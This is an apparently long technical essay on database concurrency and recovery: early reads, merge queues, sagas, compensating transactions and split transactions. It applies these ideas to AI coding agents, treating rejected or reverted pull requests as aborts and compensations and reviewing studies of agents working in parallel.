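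Guo and colleagues also derived a sufficient condition under which Bamboo should perform better: N²K⁴/2M² is less than 1/(K + 1), where N is the number of concurrent transactions, K is the number of lock requests each makes, and M is the number of items. For 32 transactions with 16 requests each on 100 million items, the left side is about three billionths and the right side about 0.06. But the formula assumes that requests are spread evenly, in which case conflicts are rare anyway. The measurements are much better evidence of how Bamboo performs with hot items.

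### The break-even point

Let p be the probability that the writer aborts. If the writer commits, a reader that went ahead saves the waiting time W. If it aborts, the reader loses L compared with having waited. Early reading pays on average when:

(1 − p)W > pL

This is the same as saying that p must be less than W/(W + L).

L is easy to overestimate. Suppose the writer aborts 8 ms after the read. A reader that went ahead has to discard those 8 ms of work, but a reader that waited would have been idle for that time, and either one can now use the correct value. The early reader's extra loss is the work it did before reading the item, which the waiting reader keeps, plus the time it takes to undo its changes. Guo and colleagues similarly point out that Bamboo's aborted readers would mostly have been waiting under Wound-Wait. They add that a rerun is often faster because the processor already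 has the data in its cache.

If a writer is waiting only for a 10 ms log write and L is 1 ms, early reading saves time on average unless p exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. On a machine that crashes once a month, the chance of a crash in any given 10 ms is about one in 260 million. If a crash does happen then, the reader loses nothing by having read early, because the crash would have ended it anyway.

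Now suppose a writer is still running and needs another 8 ms. The reader has already worked for 40 ms and would need 2 ms to undo its changes, so L is 42 ms. Early reading saves time on average only if p is below 8/50, or 16%. If the reader used the hot item first, it would have no earlier work to lose, so L would be 2 ms and early reading would save time on average if p were below 80%.

The usual advice for strict locking is to access hot items as late in a transaction as possible, so that their locks are held briefly. Guo and colleagues describe a tool called Quro that moves these accesses toward the end. When the program allows it, this shortens the wait without the risk of reading uncommitted data. But many programs need the hot value early, for example to get an order number that every later step uses.

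Bamboo's test with two hot items is a rough check on this reasoning. Guo and colleagues calculated that early reading would save 15/16 of a transaction's length in waiting. They put the extra aborts at 0.72 per transaction and assumed that each wasted at most a whole transaction. This gave a predicted gain of at least 21.7%. They measured 37%, so the average abort probably wasted less than a whole transaction.

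The formula treats p as fixed, but it changes as the writer runs. The $100 transfer between accounts may abort when it checks the balance. After that check, its program has no reason to abort, though the system may still abort it. Some databases rule out deadlocks by deciding the order of transactions before running them. Guo and colleagues describe a design by Faleiro and colleagues for such databases, in which a write becomes visible once its writer is certain to commit. Because p is then zero, readers can use the value before the commit without risking a cascading abort.

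For a writer at the end of a chain, p includes the chance that any earlier member aborts. The formula covers only one reader. Transactions that read from that reader may also have to abort, and may have more to lose, but those queuing behind it for the hot item get the item sooner. A transaction that uses only its own W and L to decide whether to read early may therefore do so too often or too rarely.

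Reruns add to the load, so p can also rise sharply when the system is busy. Bamboo's option to stop retiring individual locks helps because it lets a system go back to waiting on the items where cascades have become frequent.

### Merge queues

Software teams make the same bet when they combine code changes. Before adding a change to the shared main branch, a team runs its tests, which may take half an hour. Testing each change separately against the current main branch isn't enough, because one change may rename a function while another adds a call to the old name. Both pass their tests alone but break the program when combined. Similarly, two withdrawals can each look safe under snapshot isolation and still overdraw a pair of accounts.

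Testing and merging one change at a time avoids this but limits the team to two changes an hour. A merge queue instead tests each change on top of all the pending changes ahead of it. It tests the fourth change as if the first three had already been merged, and doesn't merge it until they have been. If the second change fails, the queue removes it and retests the third and fourth, because their earlier tests included the second.

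The benefit depends on how often changes fail. Suppose a queue tests 10 or 20 changes at once, all the tests take the same time, and failures are independent. After each round, the queue merges everything ahead of the first failure, rejects the failed change and discards the results of those behind it. The averages are:

| Chance that a change fails | Merged per round, 10 at once | Results discarded | Merged per round, 20 at once | Results discarded |
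|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 0.4 | 18.0 | 1.8 |
| 5% | 7.6 | 2.0 | 12.2 | 7.2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 15.1 |

A change that has to be retested loses almost no time compared with waiting its turn, so L in the break-even formula is mainly the cost of the test machines. That cost grows quickly when failures are common. At a 20% failure rate, doubling the machines from ten to twenty adds only 0.4 merges per round and nearly triples the discarded results. Keeping ten machines and cutting the failure rate to 5% more than doubles the merges. Some failures come from unreliable tests that reject good changes at random. Each of these failures also sends every change behind it back for retesting, so repairing the tests can speed up a queue more than buying machines.

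## Long transactions and compensating for changes others have read

A database transaction that waits for a log write holds its locks for milliseconds, but an engineer revising a design or a travel agent arranging a trip may need to keep a group of changes together for days. In *The Transaction Concept* (1981), Gray listed such long transactions among the main limits of the transaction idea. The models of the time assumed that a transaction lasts minutes at most, but he expected applications in travel, insurance and government to need weeks.

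### Why strict locking fails for long work

In 1981 the largest airlines and banks had about 10,000 terminals but only about 100 transactions running at any instant, because each lasted a second or two. If transactions lasted days, thousands would be open at once, and under strict locking each would hold its write locks until it ended. An agent who changed a flight's seat count on Monday and finished booking the customer's trip on Thursday would block all other sales on that flight for three days.

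Deadlocks would also become more common. Only about one transaction in 1,000 had to wait for a lock, and deadlocks were far rarer. But Gray cited an analysis in which deadlock frequency rises with the square of the number of transactions running and the fourth power of transaction size. Ten times as many transactions, each twice as large, would deadlock 1,600 times as often. The rule must break down once most transactions are waiting, but little work gets done at that point.

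Keeping several versions of each item doesn't solve this problem for writers. In the version-based designs that Gray examined, as in snapshot isolation, a conflict usually aborted the writer, and a transaction that runs for a week has plenty of time to encounter one.

Aborting a long transaction also discards more work. *Split-Transactions for Open-Ended Activities* (Pu, Kaiser and Hutchinson, 1988) defines a long transaction as one that lasts about as long as the average time between crashes. Suppose a machine crashes at random once a day on average, and each crash sends the transaction back to its start. A job that needs D days of uninterrupted work then takes e^D − 1 days on average, which is 1.7 days for a one-day job and 19 days for a three-day job. Saving progress every hour would cut the three-day job's average to about 3.1 days. Gray proposed save points from which a transaction can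 resume after a restart. They protect the work, but the transaction stays open and keeps its locks.

Gray's main example was a travel agent who books flights, a car and a hotel. The customer sees the trip as one transaction. The agent sees each booking as a step, while the airline treats its booking as a complete transaction that commits on its own. If the customer cancels, the agent can't abort the airline's transaction and has to run a second one to cancel the booking. Gray used the term "compensating transaction" for a transaction that corrects a committed one. Accountants have long worked this way, correcting an error with a new entry and never altering the old one.

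Gray proposed that each step return the name of its compensating transaction and the details needed to run it. The system would keep these in a user-readable log for the whole trip. If no program could handle a cancellation, the compensation might be a message asking a person for help.

### Sagas

*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) developed this approach into a general scheme. A saga is a long transaction that its designer has divided into a sequence of shorter transactions, or steps, T1 to Tn, which can interleave with other transactions. The system guarantees that either all the steps complete or compensating transactions amend the part that ran. If the saga fails after its first j steps have committed, the system runs their compensating transactions in reverse order, from Cj to C1.

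The Main Thread's *The Saga Pattern*, a newsletter article, gives an online order as an example. Its first four steps are:

| Step | What it does | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Creates the order | C1 cancels the order |
| T2 | Reserves the stock | C2 releases the stock |
| T3 | Charges the customer | C3 refunds the customer |
| T4 | Schedules the shipment | C4 cancels the shipment |

Suppose the shop has eight of the item and the charge fails at step three:

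1. T1 creates the order and commits.
2. T2 reduces the available stock from 8 to 7, commits and releases its locks.
3. The bank declines the charge, so T3 aborts. T3 never committed, so the system doesn't need C3.
4. C2 adds one to the available stock and commits.
5. C1 marks the order as cancelled and commits.

The whole run is T1 T2 C2 C1. If another customer buys one of the items between steps 2 and 4, the stock is 6 when C2 begins, and C2 raises it to 7. Restoring the old value of 8 would count an item that the shop has already sold.

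A saga can also recover by going forward. If T3 failed because the bank's computer was down, the system can try the charge again later and go on to T4, keeping the work already done. But some failures will recur however often the system retries. Gray estimated that even on perfect equipment at least one transaction in 100 would fail because of errors in data entry or authorisation. If each of ten steps has an independent 1% chance of such a failure, about one saga in ten will need compensation.

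A compensation must not abort permanently, because that would leave the saga neither finished nor undone. Once it has started, the system must restart it after every crash or deadlock until it commits. Its author must also make sure that its own logic never prevents it from committing. Suppose one step deposits $100 in an account and the owner spends the money before the saga fails. A compensating withdrawal that requires sufficient funds would fail at every attempt, so it needs another rule, such as letting the balance go negative.

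Some actions cannot be fully compensated for. The University of Washington lecture slide *Compensating Transactions* lists firing a missile and certain money transfers as examples. Such an action is safest at the end of a saga, where no later step can fail and require its reversal.

### What other transactions see

Other transactions can read the result of each step as soon as it commits. If the $100 transfer between two accounts runs as a saga, with the debit and the credit as separate steps, a program that runs between the two steps and adds up the balances will print $300 again, although this time it has read only committed values.

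The conditions on schedules protect readers from the abort of a step, but not from the reversal of a saga whose steps have committed. If a system runs each step under strict two-phase locking, the schedule of steps will be serializable and strict, but the system may still have to reverse the whole saga after other transactions have read its changes.

In the credit-limit example, suppose T1 commits before T2 reads the balance, and T3 compensates for the deposit after the cheque bounces:

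r1[x] w1[x] c1 r2[x] w2[y] c2 r3[x] w3[x] c3

The balance ends at $200 and the limit at $2,600, as in the unrecoverable schedule, yet this schedule is strict and serializable. A cascading abort would have undone T2 as well. Compensation leaves T2 in place, so someone has to work out whether its result is still acceptable.

### When the readers' work remains valid

*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) defines when compensation is sound. Let T be the transaction to undo, C its compensating transaction, and D the set of transactions that read from T. An execution of T, C and D is sound if it ends in the same state as a hypothetical run of D alone from the same starting state. Aborting T is also meant to leave the database as if T had never run, but sound compensation does this without aborting D.

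The comparison requires knowing what D would have done without T. The usual notation, a list of reads and writes, doesn't show which steps a program would have taken if it had read different values. Korth and colleagues therefore describe transactions as programs, with conditions and branches.

They place three requirements on any compensation:

1. If no other transaction used an item between T and C, C must restore the item exactly.
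2. Other transactions must see the state before C or the state after it, never a mixture.
3. If a condition was true before T, and D's transactions ensure that it is true when they finish, it must still be true after C.

These leave a wide range of possible compensations, from an ordinary undo to a program written for one application.

The easiest case is when C commutes with D. Suppose T and C each run without interruption, and write the actual run as:

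T D C

Since C and D commute, swapping them doesn't change the result:

T C D

C now immediately follows T, so by the first requirement C exactly cancels T. Only D remains, so the execution is sound. Schek and colleagues used the same kind of reordering to cancel a write against its undo step. Here it also applies when T committed long before anyone decided to undo it.

Database systems use such compensations internally. When two transactions insert different keys into an index, the keys may go on the same disk page. Restoring the page to its state before the first insertion would also erase the second key. Deleting the first key removes only that key, and the deletion commutes with inserting a different key.

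### A counter that others have incremented

If two visitors raise the museum's count from 5 to 7 and C then subtracts 1 to undo the first visitor's increment, the count is 6. The execution is sound because the count would also be 6 if only the second visitor had come. It would still be sound if a thousand other visitors had arrived before C ran.

Compensating by subtraction stops being sound if each transaction also prints the new count on a ticket. The first visitor gets ticket 6 and the second gets ticket 7. The compensating transaction C cancels the first visit and lowers the count to 6, so the next visitor also gets ticket 7. The subtraction is still the correct inverse of the addition, but it doesn't commute with a transaction that records the number. A museum that needs unique ticket numbers could void ticket 6, leave the counter alone, and keep a separate count of actual visits.

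Sometimes C can repair what the readers computed. In an example from Levy, T adds a record to a table, and a long-running program then counts the records and stores their average. Suppose the table held 10 and 20 and T added 60, so the program stored a count of 3 and an average of 30. C deletes the record, reduces the count to 2 and recalculates the average as (3 × 30 − 60)/2, which is 15. This is what the program would have stored without T, and C doesn't have to read the whole table again. But C works only because its author knew that such programs existed and what they computed. C also has to check the log to see whether one of them ran. If a manager has already set a budget using the average of 30, C won't correct the budget.

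### A purchase made because stock looked available

A shop is out of an item when transaction T records a delivery of ten. A customer's transaction then checks that there are at least four in stock and sells four. Later the shop discovers that the delivery went to another warehouse, and the compensating transaction C subtracts ten. The recorded stock is now −4. Without T, the shop would have refused the sale and the stock would have stayed at zero.

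This execution is not sound, and the compensation also breaks the third requirement. The stock was not negative before T, and the sale checked that it would not become negative, so C has to keep it nonnegative. Subtracting ten is therefore unacceptable as compensation, even though it is the exact inverse of adding ten. C could instead set the stock to zero and put the customer's four items on back order. It could also cancel the sale and refund the customer, which amounts to a cascade carried out by compensation.

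Errors in the other direction do less damage to the database. In an airline example from the same theory, a flight has 100 seats, of which 95 are reserved, and the airline has refused ten requests. T reserves the last five seats. A second customer asks for three, and the system refuses, bringing the refusals to 11. T's customer then cancels, and C releases the five seats:

| | Seats reserved | Requests refused |
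|---|---|---|
| After T, the refusal and C | 95 | 11 |
| If T had never run | 98 | 10 |

The states differ, so this is not sound either. The theory has a weaker standard for such cases. The designer names the conditions that matter, and any that would have held without T must also hold after the compensation. The airline's compensation meets this standard if the only condition is that reservations never exceed seats. Subtracting ten from the shop's stock still fails it.

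The order of a saga's steps therefore affects how much harm its failure can do. A saga that deducts stock and later returns it may cause the shop to turn away buyers, while one that adds stock and later removes it may cause the shop to sell goods it doesn't have. It is usually safer to make deductions early and additions last. In a transfer between accounts, this means debiting one account before crediting the other.

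The weaker standard covers only the conditions the designer lists, so every compensation passes if the list is empty. Both standards also apply only to the final state of the database, so they leave out the cost to the second customer, who may have paid more to fly with another airline.

### Does compensation only rename the inconsistency?

A design note published on cljdoc, a documentation site for Clojure software, rejects sagas as the basis for a database's long transactions because a saga commits partial results that every reader can see. Withdrawing a fact later doesn't undo the decisions that other transactions based on it. In a database that keeps its full history, withdrawn facts also look the same as facts that someone meant to last.

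Whether this is right about the $2,600 credit limit depends on the bank's rule. Suppose the bank reviews each limit once a year and sets it at half the balance on that day. A customer who deposited $5,000 before the review and withdrew it afterwards would have the same limit and would have broken no rule. Reversing the deposit after the review breaks no rule either, although the execution isn't sound, because the limit would be $100 without the deposit.

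Now suppose the limit must always be half the balance, and was $100 before the deposit. The third requirement then applies, because the rule held before T1 ran and T2 restored it afterward. Subtracting only the $5,000 would leave the rule broken, so the compensation must also reset the limit to $100. If the customer has already borrowed $2,000 against the higher limit, resetting it leaves a loan that the bank would not have approved, and no further write to the database can undo that loan.

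The objection is strongest against sagas as people usually write them. The designer pairs each step with a fixed inverse in advance, as in the table for the online order, and the inverse doesn't depend on who has read the result. That is enough if nobody has read it, or if later transactions only added to or subtracted from it. But if someone read the value and used it to make a decision, the compensation has to find and correct that decision, or the designer has to accept the difference knowingly. A saga's log lists its own steps and their compensations, but it doesn't record who read their results.

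### Spheres of control

An older proposal, the sphere of control, kept that record. Davies and Bjork developed it at IBM in the early 1970s, and Davies published a longer account in 1978. According to the blog post *Transaction models (Chapter 4. Transaction processing book)* (2024), they began by studying how large organisations divide up their work, contain errors and recover from them. A sphere of control is a boundary around the effects of a set of operations that someone may still need to revoke. The system has to contain those effects for as long as they can be revoked, and record which operations depend on which so that it can trace the history if faulty data turn up later.

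An office can do both with paper. Suppose a pricing department sends a draft price list to the sales staff, who need it to prepare quotations. The staff mark each quotation as provisional, and the department records who received the draft. The sphere now includes the quotations as well as the list. If the department approves the list, the staff can remove the markings. If it withdraws the list, it can use its records to trace the quotations that need correcting.

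Gray described how Davies and Bjork planned to implement this with a "general ledger". The system would store each item's past values, the times when they applied, and the chain of dependencies between transactions. When someone found an error, a compensating transaction would run, and the system would pass the new value on to each transaction that had used the old one. In the credit-limit example, reversing the deposit would lead the system to T2, which could recalculate the limit as $100. The later methods that repair transactions by rerunning only the affected parts use a similar record, but they do so before the transactions commit.

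Gray reported that the bookkeeping and expected slowness had discouraged most people who looked at the design. Graham Wood at the University of Newcastle had shown that the dependency information grows exponentially. The record for a cascading abort is much smaller, because the system can discard a transaction's entries once the transaction commits. A record for tracing errors has to keep its entries for as long as an error might be discovered, which may be years for an accounting system.

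A system that runs sagas would need to record only who had read the results of unfinished ones, and it could delete each saga's entries when the saga ended. Those entries would be enough to find the affected readers when a saga fails, but not when someone discovers a mistake in a saga that has already finished.

### Split transactions

Readers are at less risk if the long transaction releases only its finished parts. Pu and colleagues proposed split transactions to do this for what they called open-ended activities, such as engineering design and programming, in which nobody knows at the start how long the work will take or what it will involve. The person doing the work can divide it along the way, whereas a saga's designer has to divide it into steps beforehand.

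Suppose a programmer is changing two modules, F and G, in one transaction. F is finished and tested, but G will take another week. The programmer splits the transaction in two, one with the changes to F and one with the changes to G, and commits the first. Other people can now use F, and a crash can no longer destroy it. But the changes to F and G are no longer guaranteed to take effect together or not at all.

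Before splitting the transaction, the system checks that A could have run entirely before B:

- If both wrote the same item, B wrote it last.
- A read nothing that B wrote.
- B may have read what A wrote, but A must not change those items after the split.

If B used nothing that A wrote, the two are independent and can commit in either order. Otherwise B depends on A and must abort if A does. This cascading abort can spread only between transactions that came from the same split, provided the database otherwise uses strict locking, so the system doesn't have to track dependencies among other transactions.

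Splitting can also resolve a deadlock between people. In another of Pu and colleagues' examples, Bob is changing F and needs the new version of G, while Alice is changing G and needs the new version of F. With ordinary transactions, each waits for the other to commit. But each needs to know only how to call the other's code. Each can therefore write the specification for their own code first, split it off and commit it, and then finish the rest using the other's specification. The reverse operation, a join, merges one transaction into another so that their results commit together, for example when two programmers have to release their modules as a set.

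A short transaction may need a file that a long one is holding. Pu and colleagues suggest rolling the long transaction back to its last suitable splitting point and committing everything up to there. The short transaction can then run, and the long one redoes the work that was rolled back. The system chooses the point using a table of which tools it can rerun without help. It can compile a program again but can't retype a programmer's edits, so it never rolls back past the last edit to the file.

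Everyone who reads F after the split gets a committed value, and the schedule is serializable, which a saga doesn't guarantee for the work as a whole. The split depends on F being finished. If work on G shows that F was wrong, the programmer can't abort A and has to compensate for it instead, with the same difficulties over who has already used F.

The check can also miss a dependency. The log records which stored items A and B read and wrote, but the two were a single program until the split, so one part may have passed a value to the other through the program's variables. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that a full guarantee would require recording all data access and analysing how values moved through the program. When the transaction is a week of a designer's work, the designer will have carried some of those values in memory without ever entering them into the program.

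## Agents as long transactions: what counts as a read, a write and a commit

A designer who splits a week of work in two may carry a value from one half to the other in memory, where no log records it. AI agents do something similar at every step. An agent is a system that uses a language model to work through a task in many steps, with tools to read and change files, databases or servers. At each step the model works from its context, a long text that holds its instructions, the files it has opened and the results of its earlier actions. An agent may spend hours restructuring a code repository, converting a database or reconfiguring a cluster of servers while people and other agents use the same resources. If someone then rejects its changes, anyone who has built on them is like a transaction that made a dirty read.

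### Reads and writes

*Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies an agent's action as a write if it changes the shared environment and as a read if it doesn't. Opening a file is a read, while saving a file or sending a message is a write. The agent's context isn't part of the shared environment, because no one else can change it directly.

Tracing the effects of an abort also requires knowing who can see each change. For this purpose, a write is any change that others can see, and a read is anything that enters another agent's context or a person's view. An edit in an agent's private copy of the code isn't yet a write, but a message describing the edit is. The textbook theory assumes that transactions exchange information only through the database. Agents also send each other messages, so a record of who has read from whom has to cover messages as well as files. A record of files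 alone would miss an agent that changes no files but passes its decisions to others, a case that *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* describes.

### When does an agent's change commit?

A database transaction commits at a definite moment, when the system executes the commit operation. For an agent's change, the commit is whichever act ends the right to undo it, such as an approval, a merge into the main version of the code, or a release to customers. (Git, the usual version-control program, also has a command called "commit", but it only records a change on a branch, which the team can still discard.)

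In *Agentic Transaction*, Sun, Wang and Li (2026) propose that an agent's transaction should commit only if it meets the conditions of its task and preserves the system's invariants. Otherwise the system rolls back its effects or compensates for them. Meeting these conditions shows that the work is good enough to keep, but it doesn't bind anyone to keep it, and a reviewer can still reject a change that works. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examines 353 rejected pull requests (proposals to merge a change) by agents. Visible technical failures accounted for 35.7% of the rejections, and causes such as duplicate work, a newer change or inactivity accounted for 31.2%. The rest had no clear cause. So an agent that reads a change and finds no fault in it still can't tell whether the change will be kept.

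Maintainers merged about 71% of the 33,596 agent pull requests in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), ranging from 83% for OpenAI's Codex to 43% for GitHub's Copilot. If a change has a 29% chance of being rejected, then by the break-even formula for early reading, building on it before the merge saves time on average only if the wait for the merge would be more than about 0.4 times as long as the work at risk.

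Programmers may not know whether a change is final even in their own editor. According to VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes*, part of the manual for Microsoft's code editor, an agent's pending edits are already on disk, so anyone who runs the program there uses them. Selecting "Keep" removes the pending mark but doesn't record the edits in Git. Staging a file, which prepares it for a Git commit, removes the mark automatically, and in one older mode a timer can remove it without anyone having reviewed the edits. Changes that an agent makes through terminal commands never get the mark. Yet a tutorial for the same editor, VS Code's *Reviewing and controlling agent changes*, describes the edits as "not saved until you explicitly accept them". A user who believed this might let a second agent run tests in the same folder, unaware that the tests would run on the first agent's unreviewed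 edits.

Even a merge may not be final. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed merged GitHub pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 for 90 days each. Developers reverted about 11.5% of those by people, 6.1% of those by Codex and 14.5% of those by Devin, another coding agent. These rates are rough because Kraishan looked for revert messages among later changes to each pull request's most-changed file. This method misses rewrites that have no revert message and may count reverts of other changes to the same file.

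It makes more sense to treat a merge as a commit, even though it can be reversed later, because no merge would qualify if commits had to be irreversible. A revert is then compensation, since it adds a new change that cancels the old one and leaves in place whatever others have built on the old one.

### A rejected interface change

Suppose a shop keeps its price lookup, invoice program and website in separate repositories. On Monday at 10:00, agent A changes the lookup to return cents instead of dollars, so a $50 item comes back as 5000. The change passes its tests, and A puts it on a shared test server. At 11:00, agent B reads the new interface there and changes the invoice program to divide prices by 100. At noon, an engineer does the same for the website. Both changes pass their tests, and at 15:00 someone merges B's. On Tuesday morning, a reviewer rejects A's change because a partner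 company still needs prices in dollars. The merged invoice program will now bill a $50 item at 50 cents.

Call the work of A, B and the engineer T1, T2 and T3, and let x, y and z be the lookup, the invoice program and the website. The reads and writes are the same whatever the team's rule, but the commits move:

| What counts as the commit | Schedule up to the rejection | Strongest condition it meets |
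|---|---|---|
| Passing the tests | w1[x] c1 r2[x] w2[y] c2 r3[x] w3[z] c3 w4[x] c4 | Rigorous |
| Merging | w1[x] r2[x] w2[y] r3[x] w3[z] c2 a1 | None |
| Friday's release | w1[x] r2[x] w2[y] r3[x] w3[z] a1 | Recoverable |

If A's change commits when it passes the tests, it was final before anyone read it. The rejection is then a new transaction, T4, that compensates for T1. The schedule meets every condition, but the invoices are still wrong, just as the credit limit was wrong when the bank reversed a committed deposit.

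If merging is the commit, the schedule is unrecoverable. The engineer's change is still open, so it can abort if A's does, but B's has already committed. The team should have held B's merge until the reviewer had decided on A's change. That would have required a record that B had read A's interface from the test server, and neither repository contains one.

If only Friday's release counts as the commit, nothing has committed by Tuesday, so B's and the engineer's changes can both abort. But every merged change then stays provisional until Friday, and anyone who builds on one may have to abort too.

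A cascadeless rule would have made B and the engineer either wait until Tuesday or work from the merged version of the lookup, which returned dollars. Rejecting A's change would then have done no harm. But if the reviewer had approved it, an invoice program that expected dollars would have billed the $50 item at $5,000 until someone updated the program.

Rejections typically take about a day, at least for fixes meant to make programs faster. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 such fixes proposed by agents. The median time to a decision was 1.2 hours for merged fixes and 24.3 hours for rejected ones, and 26% of rejections came after more than a week. A fix that will be rejected is therefore typically visible about twenty times as long as one that will be merged, so others have more time to read it. A timer that closes inactive pull requests caused some of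 the rejections. No reason was stated for 61% of rejections, so anyone who had built on those fixes would not have learned what was wrong with them.

### Where agents differ from database transactions

A database program usually names the records it reads, whereas an agent finds out what it needs by looking around. A search counts as a read even if it finds nothing, because the agent may rely on that result. In *Tracking State Footprints*, released in October 2026, Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027) call everything a task reads and writes its footprint, and point out that no one knows it in advance. They suggest recording everything an agent observes through its tools and instructions. This is safe, but it counts many observations as reads. If an agent opens 200 files, and each has an independent 1% chance of containing a change that someone later undoes, the agent has an 87% chance of having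 to abort.

An agent's reads can include things that don't look like data, such as the policy it works under. *BEGIN AI TRANSACTION* (Mozafari, 2026) describes an agent that gathers evidence about a supplier under one company policy, then pauses for a person's approval. During the pause, the company publishes a stricter policy under the same name. The agent resumes with findings from the old policy and instructions from the new one. Mozafari examined 54 popular codebases that save the state of long-running AI workflows and found four that allowed this kind of mixing. The audit did not test whether it had happened.

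Agents are also slow between actions. Yang and colleagues point out that a model may reason for seconds or minutes, while a simple tool call takes milliseconds. If agents lock a file and reason for three minutes before each change, the file can take at most 20 updates an hour. Without the lock, one agent may change the file while another is still working from the old version. A check at the end would catch this, but only after minutes of computation. Yang and colleagues conclude that neither locking nor checking at the end is always better.

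Agents don't reliably notice such changes by themselves. *SWE-Touch* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2026) simulated users who edited the code an agent was working on in ways that conflicted with its task. When agents failed, they sometimes kept the conflicting code or replaced it without looking at the rest of the repository again.

In the textbook cascade, the system can abort a transaction that read an undone write and run the same program again on the correct value. An agent may act differently when rerun. Sun and colleagues found substantial variation when they ran data-analysis agents three times on the same ten tasks. This variation makes recovery harder. As Mozafari notes, it doesn't undermine serializability, which constrains the order of reads and writes and doesn't require repeated runs to agree.

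Mraz and colleagues propose logging every model output so that after a crash the system can replay the log up to the point of failure. The log is less useful in a cascading abort, where the reader has to run again because its input has changed. Comparing the outputs of the two runs wouldn't help much either, because the agent may write different code the second time even if the change to its input didn't affect its task. Everyone who read the first version would then have to abort as well.

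Finally, an agent's work is rarely all in one system. Mraz and colleagues distinguish three places where it leaves state. One of them is the orchestrator, the program that divides a job among several agents:

| Where the state is | Examples | Who can see it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Context, unshared files | The agent | Restore a snapshot |
| The orchestrator | Plan, status of each task | The orchestrator | Restore from its log |
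| Outside systems | Repositories, databases, web services | Everyone | Discard if staged, otherwise compensate |

Undoing a task means returning all of these to the same point. In VS Code, restoring a checkpoint brings back earlier files and removes the later conversation, but it doesn't reverse a deployment. In the price example, rejecting A's pull request doesn't remove the new lookup from the test server, so another agent could read it on Wednesday and build on a change the team believes it has aborted.

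### Testing four ways of ordering the work

Mraz and colleagues measured what happens when agents work in parallel without tracking what they read. They used four coding tasks based on real issues in open-source software. One model planned the work and another carried it out, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 alternating in the two roles. The planner could not revise its plan along the way. Each result is an average of five runs. They compared four ways of ordering the work:

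- **Sequential:** one subtask at a time.
- **Uncoordinated:** many subtasks at once, with few constraints on their order.
- **Task-ordered:** subtasks in parallel, except where the plan puts one before another.
- **Conflict-ordered:** the same, but also ordering any two subtasks if one writes something that the other reads or writes.

They counted several kinds of error. "Premature consumption" is when an agent reads another's output before the other has finished. This is a dirty read, but the measure doesn't count dirty reads of finished work, which is still uncommitted if a reviewer can reject it. In a read-after-write violation, the reader starts after the writer has finished but relies on something the writer removed. A write-after-write violation is an overwrite that the plan didn't foresee.

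Both premature consumption and read-after-write violations rose as the agents did more in parallel. Opus made sounder plans than Haiku, with fewer subtasks and fewer errors. When Haiku made the plan, error rates were about the same whether Opus or Haiku carried it out. A stronger worker apparently could not make up for dependencies missing from the plan.

| Task | What the agents had to go on | Result |
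|---|---|---|
| Pattern-matching bug | Symptoms, cause and list of files | Parallel work up to 2.4 times as fast, about 26% cheaper |
| Mathematical error | Symptoms only | Defective plans under every ordering |
| Fault in combining media objects | Symptoms and cause | Defective plans under every ordering |
| Removing an argument from Django | A plan written by a person | Sequential work correct, task-ordered work faster but incorrect |

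In the pattern-matching task, later agents repaired earlier mistakes even without coordination. Its instructions already contained all the dependencies that mattered.

The last task shows how a sensible plan can miss a dependency. The job is to remove an outdated argument from a core component of Django, a widely used framework for building websites. One agent changes the component, then three others update the code that uses it in different parts of the framework. The plan assigns those three separate files, but two of them need to edit the same test file, and one edit can hide the other, so that the tests pass without checking what they should. One agent also relies on a stored value that the first agent has deleted. It runs after the first agent, as planned, and the problem appears only when the final tests fail.

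Task ordering cut the time for this job by about 40% compared with sequential work, but it used no fewer tokens (the units of text by which providers charge) and produced an incorrect result. The researchers then returned the failed plan to the planner, which identified the missing dependencies and produced a conflict-ordered plan. The new plan succeeded with both models, was 1.23 times faster than sequential work and used about as many tokens.

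A speed-up of 1.23 times saves about 19% of the time, so the repaired plan kept roughly half of the original saving. Finding the dependencies also took a failed run. If that run took 60% as long as sequential work and the repaired one 81%, the two together took 41% longer than doing the job once sequentially. The repaired plan would save time overall if a team repeated the job often enough, or if the system could keep the sound parts of the failed run, as Mraz and colleagues suggest. The result comes from a single task and a plan that a person wrote, so the 1.23 is an example of what is possible and not an estimate for agents in general.

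### Private branches or a shared workspace

Agents can avoid most dirty reads by working on private branches. Git can give each agent a worktree, a separate folder with its own branch. According to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), agents sharing a folder can collide without noticing, but an agent's uncommitted edits in its own worktree are invisible to the others. Each agent then reads the version from which its branch started, plus its own changes, much as a transaction does under snapshot isolation. The separation isn't complete because, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), worktrees share the repository's Git directory, and permission to run a command, once saved in one worktree, can apply in all of them.

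Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, compared the two arrangements. A manager agent divided the work among two agents on PaperBench, a test of reproducing research papers, and among four on Commit0-Lite, a test of writing Python libraries. With worktrees, each agent tested its own work before submitting it, and if the merge produced a conflict, that agent had to resolve it. In the shared workspace, the manager assigned separate files and told the agents not to interfere with each other. The results with Claude Sonnet 4.5 were:

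| | Single agent | Shared workspace | Private worktrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench, score | 57.2 | 55.5 | 63.3 |
| PaperBench, steps used | 66.8 | 190.0 | 168.3 |
| Commit0-Lite, score | 53.1 | 56.1 | 59.1 |
| Commit0-Lite, steps used | 84.5 | 335.9 | 313.3 |

Worktrees gave the best scores in both tests and used fewer steps than a shared workspace. On Commit0-Lite, where the files and their dependencies are clear from the start, agents sharing a workspace still beat a single agent. On PaperBench, where the manager had to work out the structure from the paper, they did worse than a single agent.

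The worktrees took 15% longer than a single agent on PaperBench and cost about twice as much. On Commit0-Lite, they took more than twice as long and cost four times as much. The agents worked in parallel, but the manager merged their work one piece at a time. Geng and Neubig tested whether worktrees differed significantly from the single agent, but not whether they differed significantly from the shared workspace. The three-point gap between worktrees and the shared workspace on Commit0-Lite, an average over 16 libraries, could be due to chance.

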